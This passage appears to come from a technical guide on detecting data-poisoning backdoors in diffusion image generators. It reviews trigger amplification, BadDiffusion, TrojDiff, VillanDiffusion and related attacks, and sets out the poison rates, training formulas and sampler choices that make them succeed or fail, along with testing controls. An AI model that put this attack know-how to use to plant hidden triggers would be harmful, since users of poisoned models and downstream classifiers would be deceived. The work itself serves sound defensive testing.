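| ImageNette, Hello Kitty | 49.6% | 52.1% | 7.8% | 0.7% | 39.4% | 59.9% |
| Caltech15, square | 60.0% | 69.6% | 24.4% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 94.0% |
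| Caltech15, Hello Kitty | 60.0% | 52.8% | 20.6% | 4.5% | 22.1% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 69.8% | 18.6% | 0.1% | 11.5% | 88.4% |

With the square trigger on ImageNette, only 26.1% of the images were normal pictures of garbage trucks. Results were similar with two other triggers, a single-colour patch (trigger rate 69.4%) and a picture of a bomb (74.0%). They were also similar on 500 captioned pictures from LAION, a collection of images from the web, where the target was the word "dog" instead of a class. The trigger rate there was 72.2% with the square and 75.6% with Hello Kitty.

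A user who checked only image quality would not have noticed the poisoning. On ImageNette, FID was 22.912 for a normal model, 22.879 for the model with the square trigger and 22.939 for the model with the Hello Kitty trigger. On Caltech15, both poisoned models scored slightly better than the normal one. Pan and colleagues computed these scores for prompts other than the target, so the scores exclude the damaged pictures.

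The trigger detector was 99.5% accurate on ImageNette and 98.2% on Caltech15. Each figure is an overall accuracy, so it doesn't separate missed triggers from false alarms. The detector was trained on photographs where triggered images from other classes carried the target label, and the paper doesn't explain how it distinguishes a truck with a patch from a truck without one.

The clean control largely settles the worry that the detector was flagging every truck. In the first version of their paper, Pan and colleagues report that it flagged only 0.2% of a normally trained model's images as having the right content with a trigger, and they attribute even these to classifier errors. But the detector's training images included no trucks with patches, so it may have missed some in the generated set. If so, the true trigger rate was higher than 73.4%.

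### The right baseline

The trigger appeared in 73.4% of the 1,000 generated images. All of these images came from the garbage-truck prompt, so this figure should be compared with the trigger's frequency among training images that had the same prompt. Pan and colleagues first compare it with the poison rate, which was 10% of the whole training set. That comparison can make it seem that the model made the trigger seven times more common.

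With ten equal classes, about half of those contain the trigger. On ImageNette the exact figure was 49.6%, which Pan and colleagues mark with a dashed line on their plot of trigger amplification. The rise from 49.6% to 73.4% is 23.8 percentage points, or a factor of about 1.5.

The baseline depends on the number of classes as well as the poison rate. Caltech15 has 3,000 images, so a 10% poison rate means 300 triggered images alongside 200 genuine pictures of binoculars, which gives a baseline of 60%. At a 1% poison rate, the baseline is 13%.

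The formula in their appendix could mislead anyone who repeats this calculation. It takes the poison rate as a share of the images outside the target class, which gives 47.4% for ten equal classes. Their plot for CIFAR-10 shows 50.0%, so the plotted baselines must take the rate as a share of the whole training set.

Even against the right baseline, the increase is too large to be chance. With 1,000 images, the 95% interval around 73.4% runs from about 70.7% to 76.1%. This interval reflects only the randomness of sampling from one trained model, and another training run might give a different rate. Pan and colleagues repeated the amplification experiments five times and showed the variation as error bars.

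### Where the extra triggers come from

In the training data, every image with the trigger had the wrong content. On ImageNette with the square trigger, such images made up 49.6% of the training images for the target prompt and 54.0% of the generated images, a rise of only 4.4 points. The other 19.4 points of the trigger rate came from images of garbage trucks with the patch, which the training data did not contain.

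The model got the mixture of subjects roughly right. About 55% of its pictures for the prompt showed something other than a garbage truck, compared with 50% in training. But the patch spread to the pictures that did show garbage trucks, and 43% of those generated pictures had one.

The pattern is the same in three of the other four rows of the table. With Hello Kitty on Caltech15, images with the trigger and the wrong content were less common in the output than in training. CIFAR-10 is the exception. There, images with the trigger and the wrong content account for 19.8 points of the increase, and images with the trigger and the right content account for 18.6.

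Which kind of triggered image is more common depends on the poison rate. Pan and colleagues found that most generated images with the trigger had the right content at a 1% poison rate but the wrong content at 10%. They call this shift a phase transition and attribute it to the growing influence of the false labels. On ImageNette, the share of images with the trigger and the wrong content rose from 33.8% at a 5% poison rate to 54.0% at 10%, while the share with the trigger and the right content rose only from 16.4% to 19.4%. On Caltech15, the share with the trigger and the right content fell from 37.6% to 24.4%.

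"Phase transition" suggests a sharp threshold, which four poison rates aren't enough to establish. At the 10% rate, most of the generated images with the trigger had the wrong content, but the training data already contained many such images. The increase over the training data came mostly from trigger patches on images with the right content, although Pan and colleagues attribute most of it to images with the wrong content.

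Because of this shift, a tester who searches for mismatched pictures could miss a lightly poisoned model. Nearly all of its pictures may match the prompt, with a patch on some of them. In the first version of their paper, Pan and colleagues also note that their attack typically needs a higher poison rate in diffusion models than in classifiers.

Amplification can occur without mislabelled images. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues poisoned images of the target class and kept their correct labels. At a 5% poison rate, 82.0% of the generated images contained the trigger, and all of them matched the prompt. If the 5% is again a share of the whole training set, roughly half of the target class's training images had the trigger.

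Amplification also made poisoned images easier to find with three general-purpose detectors. Pan and colleagues scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. In all 54 comparisons, the score was higher on generated images than on the training set, by 0.001 to 0.252. For at least two of the detectors, they first trained a classifier on the poisoned dataset, which someone with only a downloaded model couldn't do.

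### How guidance and the sampler change the count

Pan and colleagues report that stronger guidance increases amplification, most clearly at a 10% poison rate, although guidance matters less than the poison rate. The file of their guidance plot contains detailed numbers for the square trigger on ImageNette, and the total at a guidance weight of 5 matches the 73.4% in their text.

| Guidance weight | Trigger, wrong content | Trigger, right content | Trigger rate |
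|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 5.6% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 13.0% | 65.4% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 19.4% | 73.4% |
| 10 | 55.1% | 22.6% | 77.7% |

At weight 1, the trigger rate was only 5 percentage points above the 49.6% in the training data. In most Stable Diffusion software, a weight of 1 means no guidance. If Pan and colleagues used the same convention, guidance causes most of the amplification at weight 5, rather than an error in the trigger frequency the model learned. A model could learn that frequency almost perfectly and still produce too many patches at higher guidance weights.

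This is probably because guidance favours whatever distinguishes the requested prompt from the others. The patch appears in training only with the garbage-truck prompt, so exaggerating that prompt's effect also makes the patch more likely to appear. Fish appear mostly with the fish prompt, so guidance doesn't make the model more likely to draw them when the user asks for a truck. This fits the table, where patches on the right content quadruple and those on the wrong content hardly change, but nobody has tested the explanation directly on these models.

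A tester should therefore run the count twice, once without guidance to measure how closely the model has matched the training data, and once at the model's default guidance setting to measure how often ordinary users will see the trigger.

The sampler matters about as much. On CIFAR-10, Pan and colleagues measured a trigger rate of 88.4% with the standard DDPM sampler and 63.5% with one that treats denoising as a stochastic differential equation (SDE). They suggest that the extra randomness of SDE sampling interferes with copying the trigger. This can't be the whole explanation, because the standard sampler also adds fresh noise at nearly every step.

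### Whether the effect holds more widely

In the closest later experiments, Lu and colleagues trained models with the trigger on either all or half of the target class's images. They report that the trigger appears less consistently when only half of the images have it. They judged this by how well the attack worked on classifiers trained on the models' output, rather than by counting triggers.

Their result is compatible with amplification. A model that produces the trigger in 80% of its samples after training on a set where 50% of the images contain it has amplified the trigger, but is still less consistent than a model that produces it every time. Counting triggers in samples from their half-poisoned models would show whether the trigger became more or less frequent than in the training data.

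Their triggers may be amplified less, because several are faint patterns spread over the image. Lu and colleagues explain that denoising tends to remove fine details as if they were noise. Stable Diffusion also works on a compressed version of the image, which blurs such details. A bold square should survive both processes better than a faint texture, so the figures for the square are a poor guide to how often a subtle trigger will appear.

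The counting procedure also works for flow-based generators, since it uses only the generated images. But all these figures come from diffusion models, so the expected trigger rate may differ for flow-based generators.

### What a high count shows

If the trigger appears in 73.4% of the poisoned model's pictures and almost never in the control's, the poisoned model has learned to draw it. Showing that the model has linked the trigger to the prompt requires also counting how often it appears with other prompts. For those prompts, Pan and colleagues rely on FID, which would hardly change if a small patch appeared in a few percent of the pictures.

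Pan and colleagues have separate evidence for the link from using a diffusion model as a classifier. The method adds noise to an image, denoises it with each possible label and picks the label with the lowest error. On CIFAR-10 with a 10% poison rate, they report that a poisoned model used this way gave the target label to 98.57% of images with the square trigger. When they ignored the highest 10% of the loss values, the figure fell to 45.66%. Their explanation is that the model has a high error around the patch when the label isn't the target, as it would if it had learned to associate the patch only with the target label.

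Pictures that don't match the prompt are weaker evidence of a backdoor. Pan and colleagues also trained a model on mislabelled images without any trigger, and 51.8% of its pictures for the garbage-truck prompt showed something else. A tester who counted only mismatches would get much the same result from an innocent labelling mistake as from an attack.

A high trigger rate doesn't show why the pattern was in the training data. If many of a dataset's truck photographs came from one agency and had its watermark in the corner, the model could learn to draw the watermark on trucks. If the attacker wanted to corrupt a classifier later trained on the generated pictures, the count also doesn't show that the attack succeeds.

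### Copying as a rival explanation

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce their training images almost exactly. A poisoned model might therefore be reproducing memorized photographs that contain the patch, without having learned anything general about it.

The garbage trucks with patches are strong evidence that the model isn't only copying poisoned photographs. No training image combined a garbage truck with the trigger, so 19.4% of the generated images can't be such copies. The model must have combined a truck and a patch that appeared only separately in its training images. The truck could still be a close copy of a clean photograph, with the patch added.

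Classification errors could wrongly place some images in this group. If the classifier labeled a church with a patch as a truck, a plain copy would look like a new combination. To account for the whole 19.4%, though, it would have to misclassify about a quarter of all the images with triggers in this way. Inspecting the images would show whether it did, and Pan and colleagues show examples of trucks with patches.

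Copying is a more plausible explanation for the pictures with the wrong content. To measure copying, Pan and colleagues used SSCD, a network trained to recognise copied images. SSCD turns each picture into a list of features, and the similarity score measures how closely a generated picture's features match those of its nearest training image. They compared a model whose poisoned images were chosen at random with one whose poisoned images already had duplicates in the training set.

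The plot of the 200 closest matches shows much more copying when the duplicates were poisoned. The similarity scores rose from below 0.3 to well above it, and even at 0.3 the pairs looked strikingly alike. But these matches are the most extreme cases, so they don't show what share of all the output was copied.

In a further test, they trained on the same images with and without the trigger. Three example pairs scored 0.544, 0.532 and 0.488 with it, and 0.308, 0.306 and 0.424 without it. They conclude that poisoning makes copying worse. Some of the difference may arise simply because sharing a patch makes two pictures more alike.

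If copying were the main source of triggers, a large increase in copying should bring a large increase in triggers. Adding the two triggered groups in the results of Pan and colleagues gives these trigger rates:

| Dataset and poison rate | Trigger in training images | Random images poisoned | Duplicates poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 5% | 33.0% | 50.2% | 56.1% |
| ImageNette, 10% | 49.6% | 73.4% | 74.2% |
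| Caltech15, 5% | 42.9% | 90.4% | 94.3% |
| Caltech15, 10% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 99.0% |

Poisoning duplicated images instead of randomly chosen ones raised the trigger rate by 0.8 to 5.9 percentage points. With randomly chosen images, the rate was already 17 to 48 points above the trigger's share of the training data. Copying therefore probably contributes to the count, but most of the amplification occurs without the extra copying that duplicates cause.

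A tester with the training data can directly check whether a suspect model is copying training images. The tester covers the patch in each triggered picture, so that it can't affect the similarity score, and finds the most similar training image. The tester then finds the most similar training image for real photographs of the same subject that weren't in the training set. If the generated pictures are no closer to the training images than these photographs are, copying is an unlikely explanation.

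A tester who doesn't have the training data can ask a text-to-image model for scenes it is unlikely to have seen, such as a garbage truck on a frozen lake. If the patch appears in those images too, the model isn't just reproducing a stored photograph of a mislabelled church.

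## Sampling from noise that carries the trigger

A noise-trigger backdoor stays hidden when a model starts from ordinary noise, so counting triggers in ordinary samples will not detect it. A tester who knows the suspected trigger can add it to the starting noise and check whether the model generates the attacker's target.

### How BadDiffusion links the trigger to the target

For BadDiffusion's poisoned examples, Chou and colleagues replace the ordinary forward process with this one:

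x'_t = √ᾱ_t · x'_0 + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x'_0 is the target, such as the picture of the cat, and r is a training photograph with the trigger stamped on it. The first two terms are the mean. The target fades into noise centred on r, whereas in the ordinary process an image fades into noise centred on zero. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the weights of the target and r are 0.28 and 0.72 at step 500, and 0.006 and 0.994 at step 1000.

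The sampler is the standard one, so the network's predictions have to remove the trigger. On poisoned examples, the network therefore learns to predict the noise plus a fraction of r:

ε + c_t · r, where c_t = (1 − √α_t) · √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 − α_t)

At the noisiest steps, c_t is about a half. Before subtracting the prediction, the sampler multiplies it by (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t), which turns the extra term into (1 − √α_t) · r. It then divides everything by √α_t. The weight of r that remains is

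[(1 − √ᾱ_t) − (1 − √α_t)] / √α_t = 1 − √ᾱ_(t−1)

This is the weight r has one step earlier in the forward process, so the trigger shrinks at each step and reaches zero in the finished image.

The starting noise contains no cat. But in training, every input with the trigger also had a faint cat in it, so the network treats this input as if it had one too. The noise it predicts is what remains of the input after removing the trigger and the expected cat. Sampling subtracts this predicted noise a little at a time, and the cat gradually appears.

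For this to work, the network has to recognise the trigger under the noise. Suppose the trigger is a grey box of 14 × 14 pixels that adds 0.5 to each of its 588 colour values. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 hides that shift in any single value. But the average of 588 noise values has a standard deviation of only 0.041, so a shift of 0.5 in the average is easy to detect.

At test time, Chou and colleagues started from noise drawn from N(g, I), whose mean is the trigger g on a blank background instead of on a photograph. They also gave the model damaged photographs to repair. It repaired those without the trigger and produced the target from those with it.

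### Why the sampler matters

TrojDiff, the method of Chen and colleagues, changes the sampler as well as the training. Its forward process is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (γ · ε + μ), where μ = (1 − γ) · δ

δ is the trigger image and γ controls how much noise remains, 0.6 in their main experiments with the Hello Kitty trigger. The network still learns to predict ε alone. The attacker's sampler subtracts μ itself, so it needs to be given the trigger. A tester who feeds TrojDiff's noise to a standard sampler isn't running the attack as designed, and a failure there says little about the model.

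*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) generalises BadDiffusion to other kinds of diffusion model and to samplers that the attacker doesn't control. It replaces the weight 1 − √ᾱ_t with a general correction term and adjusts the training target for the kind of sampler the victim will use.

That adjustment is needed because deterministic samplers, which add no fresh noise, subtract only about half as much of the network's prediction at each step, so the extra term in BadDiffusion removes the trigger at half the required rate. Chou and colleagues tested this with a 10% poison rate and the same stop sign as trigger and target. The mean squared error between the generated images and the target was 0.0095 with the standard sampler and 0.128 with DDIM. An untampered model scored 0.148 with the standard sampler, so the attack had almost entirely failed under DDIM.

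Some samplers clip the estimated clean image to the valid pixel range at every step, which can also hide a backdoor. With a grey box as the trigger, a hat as the target and a 20% poison rate, clipping reduced the similarity score described below from 1.00 to 0.28, while FID on ordinary noise stayed at 8.9. In the VillanDiffusion experiments, however, most deterministic samplers still produced the target with clipping on.

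A tester should therefore use at least one standard sampler and one deterministic one, with clipping off. If the suspected attack has its own sampler, the tester needs that too.

### Running the test

The tester draws many starting noise images and generates two pictures from each, one from the unchanged noise and one from the noise with the trigger added. Both runs should use the same sampler and the same random noise at each step, so that the trigger is the only difference between them.

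When the target is a fixed image, the tester measures how close each output is to it. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared pixel differences and is zero for a perfect copy. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Chou and colleagues averaged both measures over outputs from 10,000 noise inputs that carried the trigger.

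For a target class, such as horses, Chen and colleagues defined the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of outputs that a classifier labels as that class. They found that the classifier recognised 90.0% of real CIFAR-10 test images of horses, which is roughly how high the ASR can go. The backdoored model's ASR was 90.1% with the Hello Kitty trigger and 79.3% with the white patch, so the patch attack was closer to complete than its ASR alone would make it seem.

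Generated images can score higher than real ones, though. On one class of celebrity faces, the generated images scored 96.9% and the real ones 89.6%, probably because the generated faces were more typical of the class.

A CIFAR-10 model that treated triggered noise like ordinary noise would still generate a horse about 10% of the time. An ASR of 12% would therefore be close to chance if the target were horses, but very strong evidence of a backdoor if it were one particular picture of Mickey Mouse.

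If all 100 samples generated from noise carrying the trigger show the target, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true rate at which the trigger produces the target is about 97% (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). If only 16 samples are generated and all show the target, the bound is about 83%.

### Choosing a threshold for success

Computing an ASR from MSE requires a cut-off. In the VillanDiffusion paper, Chou and colleagues count a sample as a success if its MSE from the target is below a threshold φ, and the choice of φ can determine the result.

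An untampered model's output gives an upper limit for φ, which depends on the target. When Chou and colleagues ran triggered noise through a clean CIFAR-10 model in their earlier work, the average MSE between the output and the target was 0.106 for the Corner target, 0.241 for the hat and 0.338 for a shoe. A threshold of 0.15 would therefore reject the clean model's typical output for the hat and the shoe but accept it for Corner.

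A sensible threshold lies well below the error of the controls and slightly above that of a good copy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.01 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 0.1, which is visible but leaves the picture recognisable. The tester should report the ASR at several thresholds and show the full distribution of errors, so that readers can see whether the choice of threshold matters. It hardly matters if the outputs fall into two well-separated groups.

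Some published rates are hard to compare because they come without a cut-off. *UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines ASR as the percentage of triggered starts that generate the target image, but gives no numerical cut-off for a match. For one trigger, it reports an ASR of 43.75% but an average SSIM of 0.62. Some of the outputs counted as failures must have resembled the target at least partly, and a looser cut-off might have counted them as successes.

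### Three controls

A high ASR from triggered noise has several possible explanations. Each of these controls changes one part of the test:

| Run | Result if the backdoor works as intended | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise, suspect model | Normal images, almost never the target | The model often produces the target anyway |
| Triggered noise, clean model | Not the target, or no more often than chance | The trigger pushes any model towards this output |
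| Different pattern of equal strength, suspect model | Not the target | The model produces the target from any unusual noise |

The first control can fail even when the attack seems to work very well. In VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to produce a target image whenever a trigger word appeared at the end of a caption. They tried ten triggers and measured how much each changed the caption's numerical representation. When a trigger barely changed the representation, the model produced the target about as often from ordinary captions as from triggered ones.

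The word "anonymous" worked well as a trigger on a dataset of celebrity faces but poorly on a dataset of Pokémon pictures, where it changed the captions less. A tester who tried only triggered captions could record a high attack success rate (ASR) for a model that responds the same way to captions with and without the trigger.

The FID of samples generated from ordinary noise is part of this control, since the attacker wants normal images when the trigger is absent. But a good FID doesn't rule out a few target images among thousands of normal ones, so the tester should search for them directly.

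The comparison model for FID also needs as much fine-tuning as the backdoored model. Chen and colleagues report an FID of 3.18 for their original CIFAR-10 model and 4.60 after further training on clean data. Their backdoored models scored between 4.59 and 4.81, which is noticeably worse than the original, but nearly all of the difference comes from the fine-tuning.

For the second control, the tester runs the same triggered noise through a clean model. This control matters most when the target resembles the trigger or is common in the training data. If the attack has its own sampler, the clean model should use it too, because the sampler may produce part of the effect.

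The third control uses the suspect model again, but with an altered trigger. If the trigger is a grey box in one corner, the tester could move the box to another corner, make it darker instead of lighter, or scatter its pixel values across the image. All three changes preserve the sum of squared pixel values, a simple measure of the trigger's strength. Scattering destroys the shape, so a model that responds to the moved box but not to the scattered pixels is probably responding to boxes in general.

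Matching the strength matters, since a weaker pattern may fail only because it is weak. Chou and colleagues trained separate models with grey boxes of different sizes at a 5% poison rate. For the hat target, the SSIM was 0.94 with an 18 × 18 box and 0.03 with a 4 × 4 box.

If the other patterns also produce the target, the model still has a backdoor, provided the first two controls came out as expected. But the tester can't conclude that the suspected pattern is the one the attacker used. The real trigger might be a similar pattern, or the model might have learned to respond to any shift in the noise.

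### What a clean model does with triggered noise

Triggered noise can prevent even a clean model from producing a normal image, depending on the type of model. In the UIBDiffusion experiments, DDPM models with a 0% poison rate produced black images from triggered noise, while a noise-conditional score network (NCSN), another kind of diffusion model, produced normal images under the same conditions.

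The BadDiffusion results fit this. The clean model's MSE from the hat was 0.241 with both the grey-box trigger and the stop-sign trigger. When the target was the grey box, the error was 0.121 whether the target box was in the same place as the trigger or shifted. If the clean model had copied the trigger, the error for the unshifted box would have been much smaller. All-black images would give this pattern, because their error depends only on the brightness of the target.

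The sampler's rescaling is the likely cause. A clean network hasn't learned to remove the trigger. If it predicted the noise perfectly but left the trigger in place, dividing by √α_t at every step would magnify the trigger by 1/√ᾱ_T, or about 157 times over 1,000 steps. The magnified trigger would be far outside the valid pixel range, and the network wasn't trained on such inputs. This may be why generation breaks down, but it doesn't explain why the whole picture turns black.

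NCSN keeps the image at full strength and adds more and more noise to it, so sampling starts from noise much stronger than the trigger. The trigger is probably too faint to affect the samples.

Black images from a suspect DDPM are not evidence of a backdoor, even though they look like a response to the trigger, because a clean DDPM may produce them too. Nor do normal images from an NCSN show that the model is unusually robust. In both cases the tester has to compare the suspect with a clean model of the same type.

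This may also explain an odd result from Chen and colleagues. Their ASR for horses was 0% after 20,000 steps of backdoor training and 85.9% after 50,000. If the early model had produced normal pictures from triggered noise, about 10% of them should have been horses. The 0% rate suggests that it was producing either unrecognisable images or pictures from only a few other classes.

### When the trigger comes out instead of the target

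Sometimes the trigger itself appears in the output. A denoising network separates its input into noise, which the sampler removes, and everything else, which becomes the picture. If the trigger remains in the output, the network has treated it as part of the picture. This doesn't show that the model has learned the link between the trigger and the target.

Chen and colleagues saw this when they varied the amount of noise mixed with the trigger. At γ = 0.3, the starting image was 70% Hello Kitty, and some outputs contained the trigger. They suggest that the input had too little randomness for the model to generate varied pictures of horses. At γ = 0.9, the trigger was so faint that the model sometimes processed the input as ordinary noise and generated something other than a horse.

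The white-patch trigger gave a clearer case. When the researchers removed all the noise from the patch (γ = 0), a grey patch always appeared in the corner of the output. Their usual setting leaves 10% noise there. Removing it lowered attack precision, the share of outputs that fall within the range of real images of the target class, from 75.3% to 40.1% for handwritten eights, but hardly changed it for horses (72.7% and 73.2%).

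An output can therefore contain both the target and the trigger, and a score for the whole image may not reveal the trigger. With Mickey Mouse as the target, the MSE rose from 0.000015 to 0.0024 when the patch had no noise. Despite this 160-fold increase, the image would still pass a threshold of 0.01. A 3 × 3 patch that is wrong by half the pixel range would alone give a 32 × 32 image an MSE of 0.0022, so the patch may account for nearly all of the error. The tester should measure the trigger's area separately and look at some of the images.

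The opposite mistake is to count copying as success. If a tester scores a model by the brightness of the corner where the white patch was, the score rises just as much when the model only passes the patch through from the input as when it has learned to draw one there. BadDiffusion's NoShift target has the same problem, because it is the trigger in its original position, so a perfect copy of the trigger would have an MSE of zero.

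With the same sampler, the clean model has an error of 0.121 on that target, so it doesn't copy the box. This largely rules out copying as the explanation for BadDiffusion's result. A tester can also move the trigger in the starting noise. The pattern in the output should move with it if the model is copying, and should stay where it was or disappear if the model has learned a fixed target.

### BadDiffusion at different poison rates

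Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public CIFAR-10 model for 50 epochs at poison rates from 5% to 90% of the whole training set. The table gives their results for the hat target, averaged over three training runs. The FID scores are for images sampled from ordinary noise, and the 0% row shows the original clean model.

| Poison rate | Grey box: MSE | SSIM | FID | Stop sign: MSE | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
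| 0% | 0.241 | 0.00 | 14.83 | 0.241 | 0.00 | 14.83 |
| 5% | 0.158 | 0.31 | 8.53 | 0.080 | 0.65 | 8.32 |
| 10% | 0.0070 | 0.97 | 8.81 | 0.0043 | 0.98 | 7.57 |
| 20% | 0.000012 | 1.00 | 8.89 | 0.00049 | 1.00 | 8.17 |
| 50% | 0.000015 | 1.00 | 10.25 | 0.000013 | 1.00 | 7.77 |
| 90% | 0.0000098 | 1.00 | 19.09 | 0.0000028 | 1.00 | 7.77 |

The paper concludes that 5% is enough for an effective attack in most settings, but 10% is a safer figure. Across all ten combinations of trigger and target, the SSIM was between 0.27 and 0.65 at 5%, and at least 0.92 at 10%.

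An average SSIM of 0.65 could mean that every output is a blurred hat, or that about two thirds are good hats and the rest are failures. If each failure has the clean model's MSE of 0.241 and each success has an MSE near zero, the average MSE of 0.080 implies that about 67% of the outputs are hats. The same calculation gives 34% for the grey box. Both percentages are close to the SSIM values of 0.65 and 0.31, as a mixture of successes and failures would predict. The calculation assumes that failures look like the clean model's output, so confirming the mixture would require the individual scores.

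Han and colleagues report a similarly mixed result for VillanDiffusion, with an attack success rate of 56% at a 5% poison rate. Their own trigger reached 100% at the same poison rate, so the poison rate alone doesn't determine whether the attack works.

The length of training matters too. Chou and colleagues also trained BadDiffusion from scratch for 400 epochs. At a 5% poison rate with the grey box and hat, the SSIM was 1.00, compared with 0.31 after 50 epochs of fine-tuning, but the FID was worse, at 18.01 instead of 8.53. So if a briefly trained model doesn't produce the target image, that doesn't show the dataset is harmless.

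Near the point where the attack starts to work, results also seem to vary widely between training runs. For the grey box and hat at a 5% poison rate after 50 epochs, the paper reports an SSIM of 0.312 in one place and 0.675 in another. Finding the lowest poison rate at which an attack works therefore requires training several models at each rate, because sampling from one model with more seeds won't reveal this variation.

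Larger images needed more poisoning. With eyeglasses as the trigger and the cat as the target, the MSE was 0.385 for the clean face model, 0.0033 at a 20% poison rate and 0.00026 at 30%.

Most poisoned models had a better FID than the original, more plausibly because of the extra training than the poisoning. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model on clean data for comparison, but they give its FID as 28.59 and call this better than the original's 14.83. Lower is better, so either the number or the description must be wrong, and we can't tell from their results how much poisoning affects ordinary images.

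### The BackdoorDM benchmark

Lin and colleagues reran several of these attacks in one framework, which makes the numbers easier to compare. They tested four noise-trigger methods on CIFAR-10, with a cat as the target and a 10% poison rate. One of the methods, InviBackdoor, uses a nearly invisible trigger.

| Method | MSE from target | FID on ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.020 | 18.21 |
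| VillanDiffusion | 0.030 | 13.50 |
| TrojDiff | 0.070 | 19.71 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 58.19 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that attacks with a fixed target image perform well and generally to a similar degree. This overstates the performance of the last two. An MSE of 0.07 means a typical pixel error of about 0.26 if every output is equally wrong, or a substantial share of complete failures if most outputs are right. The table has no row for a clean model given triggered noise, so a reader can't tell how much of each result is due to the attack. The benchmark also doesn't report an ASR for these attacks.

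The errors are larger than in the original papers. Chou and colleagues measured an MSE between 0.0026 and 0.0095 for BadDiffusion at a 10% poison rate, and TrojDiff had an MSE of about 0.00001 with Mickey Mouse as the target. The targets differ, and probably some training settings too, so the larger errors don't mean that the replication failed. But they do show that a tester can't use the original figures as the expected MSE of a working backdoor.

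For text-to-image models, the benchmark shows that the ASR depends heavily on how the images are classified. Lin and colleagues tested attacks meant to replace a dog with a cat when the prompt contains a trigger, and measured ASR with both an image classifier and GPT-4o. EvilEdit's ASR was 37.1% with the classifier and 61.1% with GPT-4o. For an object-replacing version of BadT2I, it was 24.8% and 40.3%. Comparing both methods with human labels on a sample of the images would show which is more accurate.

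An attack can also have a high ASR when the images lose most of the other details in the prompt. The RickRolling attack put a cat in 96.8% of images, by GPT-4o's count, but kept only 5.5% of the other details. EvilEdit had a lower ASR but kept 85.3%, so it came closer to the intended behaviour if the attacker wanted only the animal to change.

The benchmark's result for Pan and colleagues' attack needs a similar check on ordinary prompts. The attack's ASR for producing a patch was 34.1%, against 99.6% for BadT2I. Lin and colleagues suggest that their longer, more realistic captions made it less effective. But the poisoned model matched only 19.5% of the details in ordinary prompts, compared with 84.5% for BadT2I, and its FID was 105.2. The low ASR may reflect this severe damage to the model's image generation more than any weakness in the attack.

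### Testing two triggers together

The trigger in some attacks can be a pattern in the noise, a phrase in the prompt, or both. The general formula of Lin and colleagues has separate training terms for the two, and VillanDiffusion can use either. If a tester supplies both triggers at once and gets the target 95% of the time, that result might come entirely from the phrase.

To find out which triggers the backdoor needs, a tester can do four sampling runs with the same seeds, using neither trigger, the phrase alone, the noise pattern alone, and both. If the phrase alone gives the same 95% as both together and the noise pattern alone gives 0%, the model has a text backdoor, and the joint test provides no evidence that it learned the noise trigger. If each alone gives almost 0% but the two together give 95%, the backdoor needs the combination, and testing the triggers only one at a time would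 have missed it.

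## Whether a reproduced trigger makes the attack work

In Data-Chain Backdoor, the attack of Lu and colleagues, a user trains a classifier on the generated pictures, and the attacker wants that classifier to give a wrong label. The attack can fail at this last step even when the trigger appears in most of the pictures, so the tester has to train a classifier as well.

### Testing the classifier

The tester generates the same number of pictures for every class from ordinary noise and prompts, as a user would, and trains a classifier on these pictures, alone or mixed with real photographs. The classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered real test images that it labels correctly. To measure the attack success rate (ASR), the tester stamps the trigger on real test images from every class except the target and counts how many the classifier assigns to the target class.

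Including images from the target class in the test inflates the ASR. With ten equally sized classes, a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger would still have an ASR of 10%, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class.

Two more classifiers with the same architecture and training give the ASR a context. One trains on pictures from a clean control model, since some trigger patterns push even an untampered classifier towards the target label. The other trains on real images that the tester has poisoned directly, which measures how well the trigger works without a diffusion model in between. The share of the effect that survives the diffusion model is then

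(ASR through generated images − ASR of the clean control) / (ASR by direct poisoning − ASR of the clean control)

If the three figures are 60%, 4% and 98%, the result is 56/94, or about 0.60.

The directly poisoned set should have the trigger on the same share of each class as the generated set. If 73% of the generated target-class pictures contain the trigger, the tester stamps it on 73% of the real target-class pictures. Since the number of triggers is then the same, any remaining gap must come from the generated pictures themselves.

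### Data-Chain Backdoor on CIFAR-10

Lu and colleagues ran most of this test. They trained diffusion models from scratch on CIFAR-10 after adding the trigger to all or half of one class's images and leaving every label correct. They then trained a standard classifier, PreAct-ResNet18, on equal numbers of generated images and clean real ones.

Poisoning a whole class alters 10% of the diffusion model's training set but only about 5% of the classifier's, because half of the classifier's images are clean photographs. Lu and colleagues therefore compared poisoning a whole class with direct poisoning of 5% of a real training set, and poisoning half a class with direct poisoning of 2.5%.

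SIG, Narcissus and COMBAT use triggers that are harder to see than a bold square. SIG adds a faint wave pattern across the whole image, Narcissus adds a pattern computed to resemble the target class's features, and COMBAT adds a pattern that a separate network learns to produce. The clean diffusion model's FID was 9.03.

| Trigger | Target-class images poisoned | ASR, direct poisoning | ASR, generated images | FID |
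|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | All | 96.80% | 99.61% | 9.47 |
| SIG | Half | 91.43% | 76.30% | 9.42 |
| Narcissus | All | 98.79% | 63.29% | 9.01 |
| Narcissus | Half | 97.88% | 58.61% | 9.05 |
| COMBAT | All | 97.72% | 75.03% | 8.99 |
| COMBAT | Half | 93.28% | 63.51% | 9.02 |

With the whole class poisoned, SIG worked slightly better through the diffusion model than by direct poisoning. The larger training set may have helped. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the mixed set could contain up to 5,000 triggered pictures, while 5% of the real set is 2,500. With half the class poisoned, SIG did much worse through the diffusion model, at 76.30% against 91.43% by direct poisoning. If the model drew the trigger in half of its target-class pictures, the mixed set still had twice as many triggered pictures as the directly poisoned set, so the number of triggered pictures alone doesn't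 determine how well the attack works.

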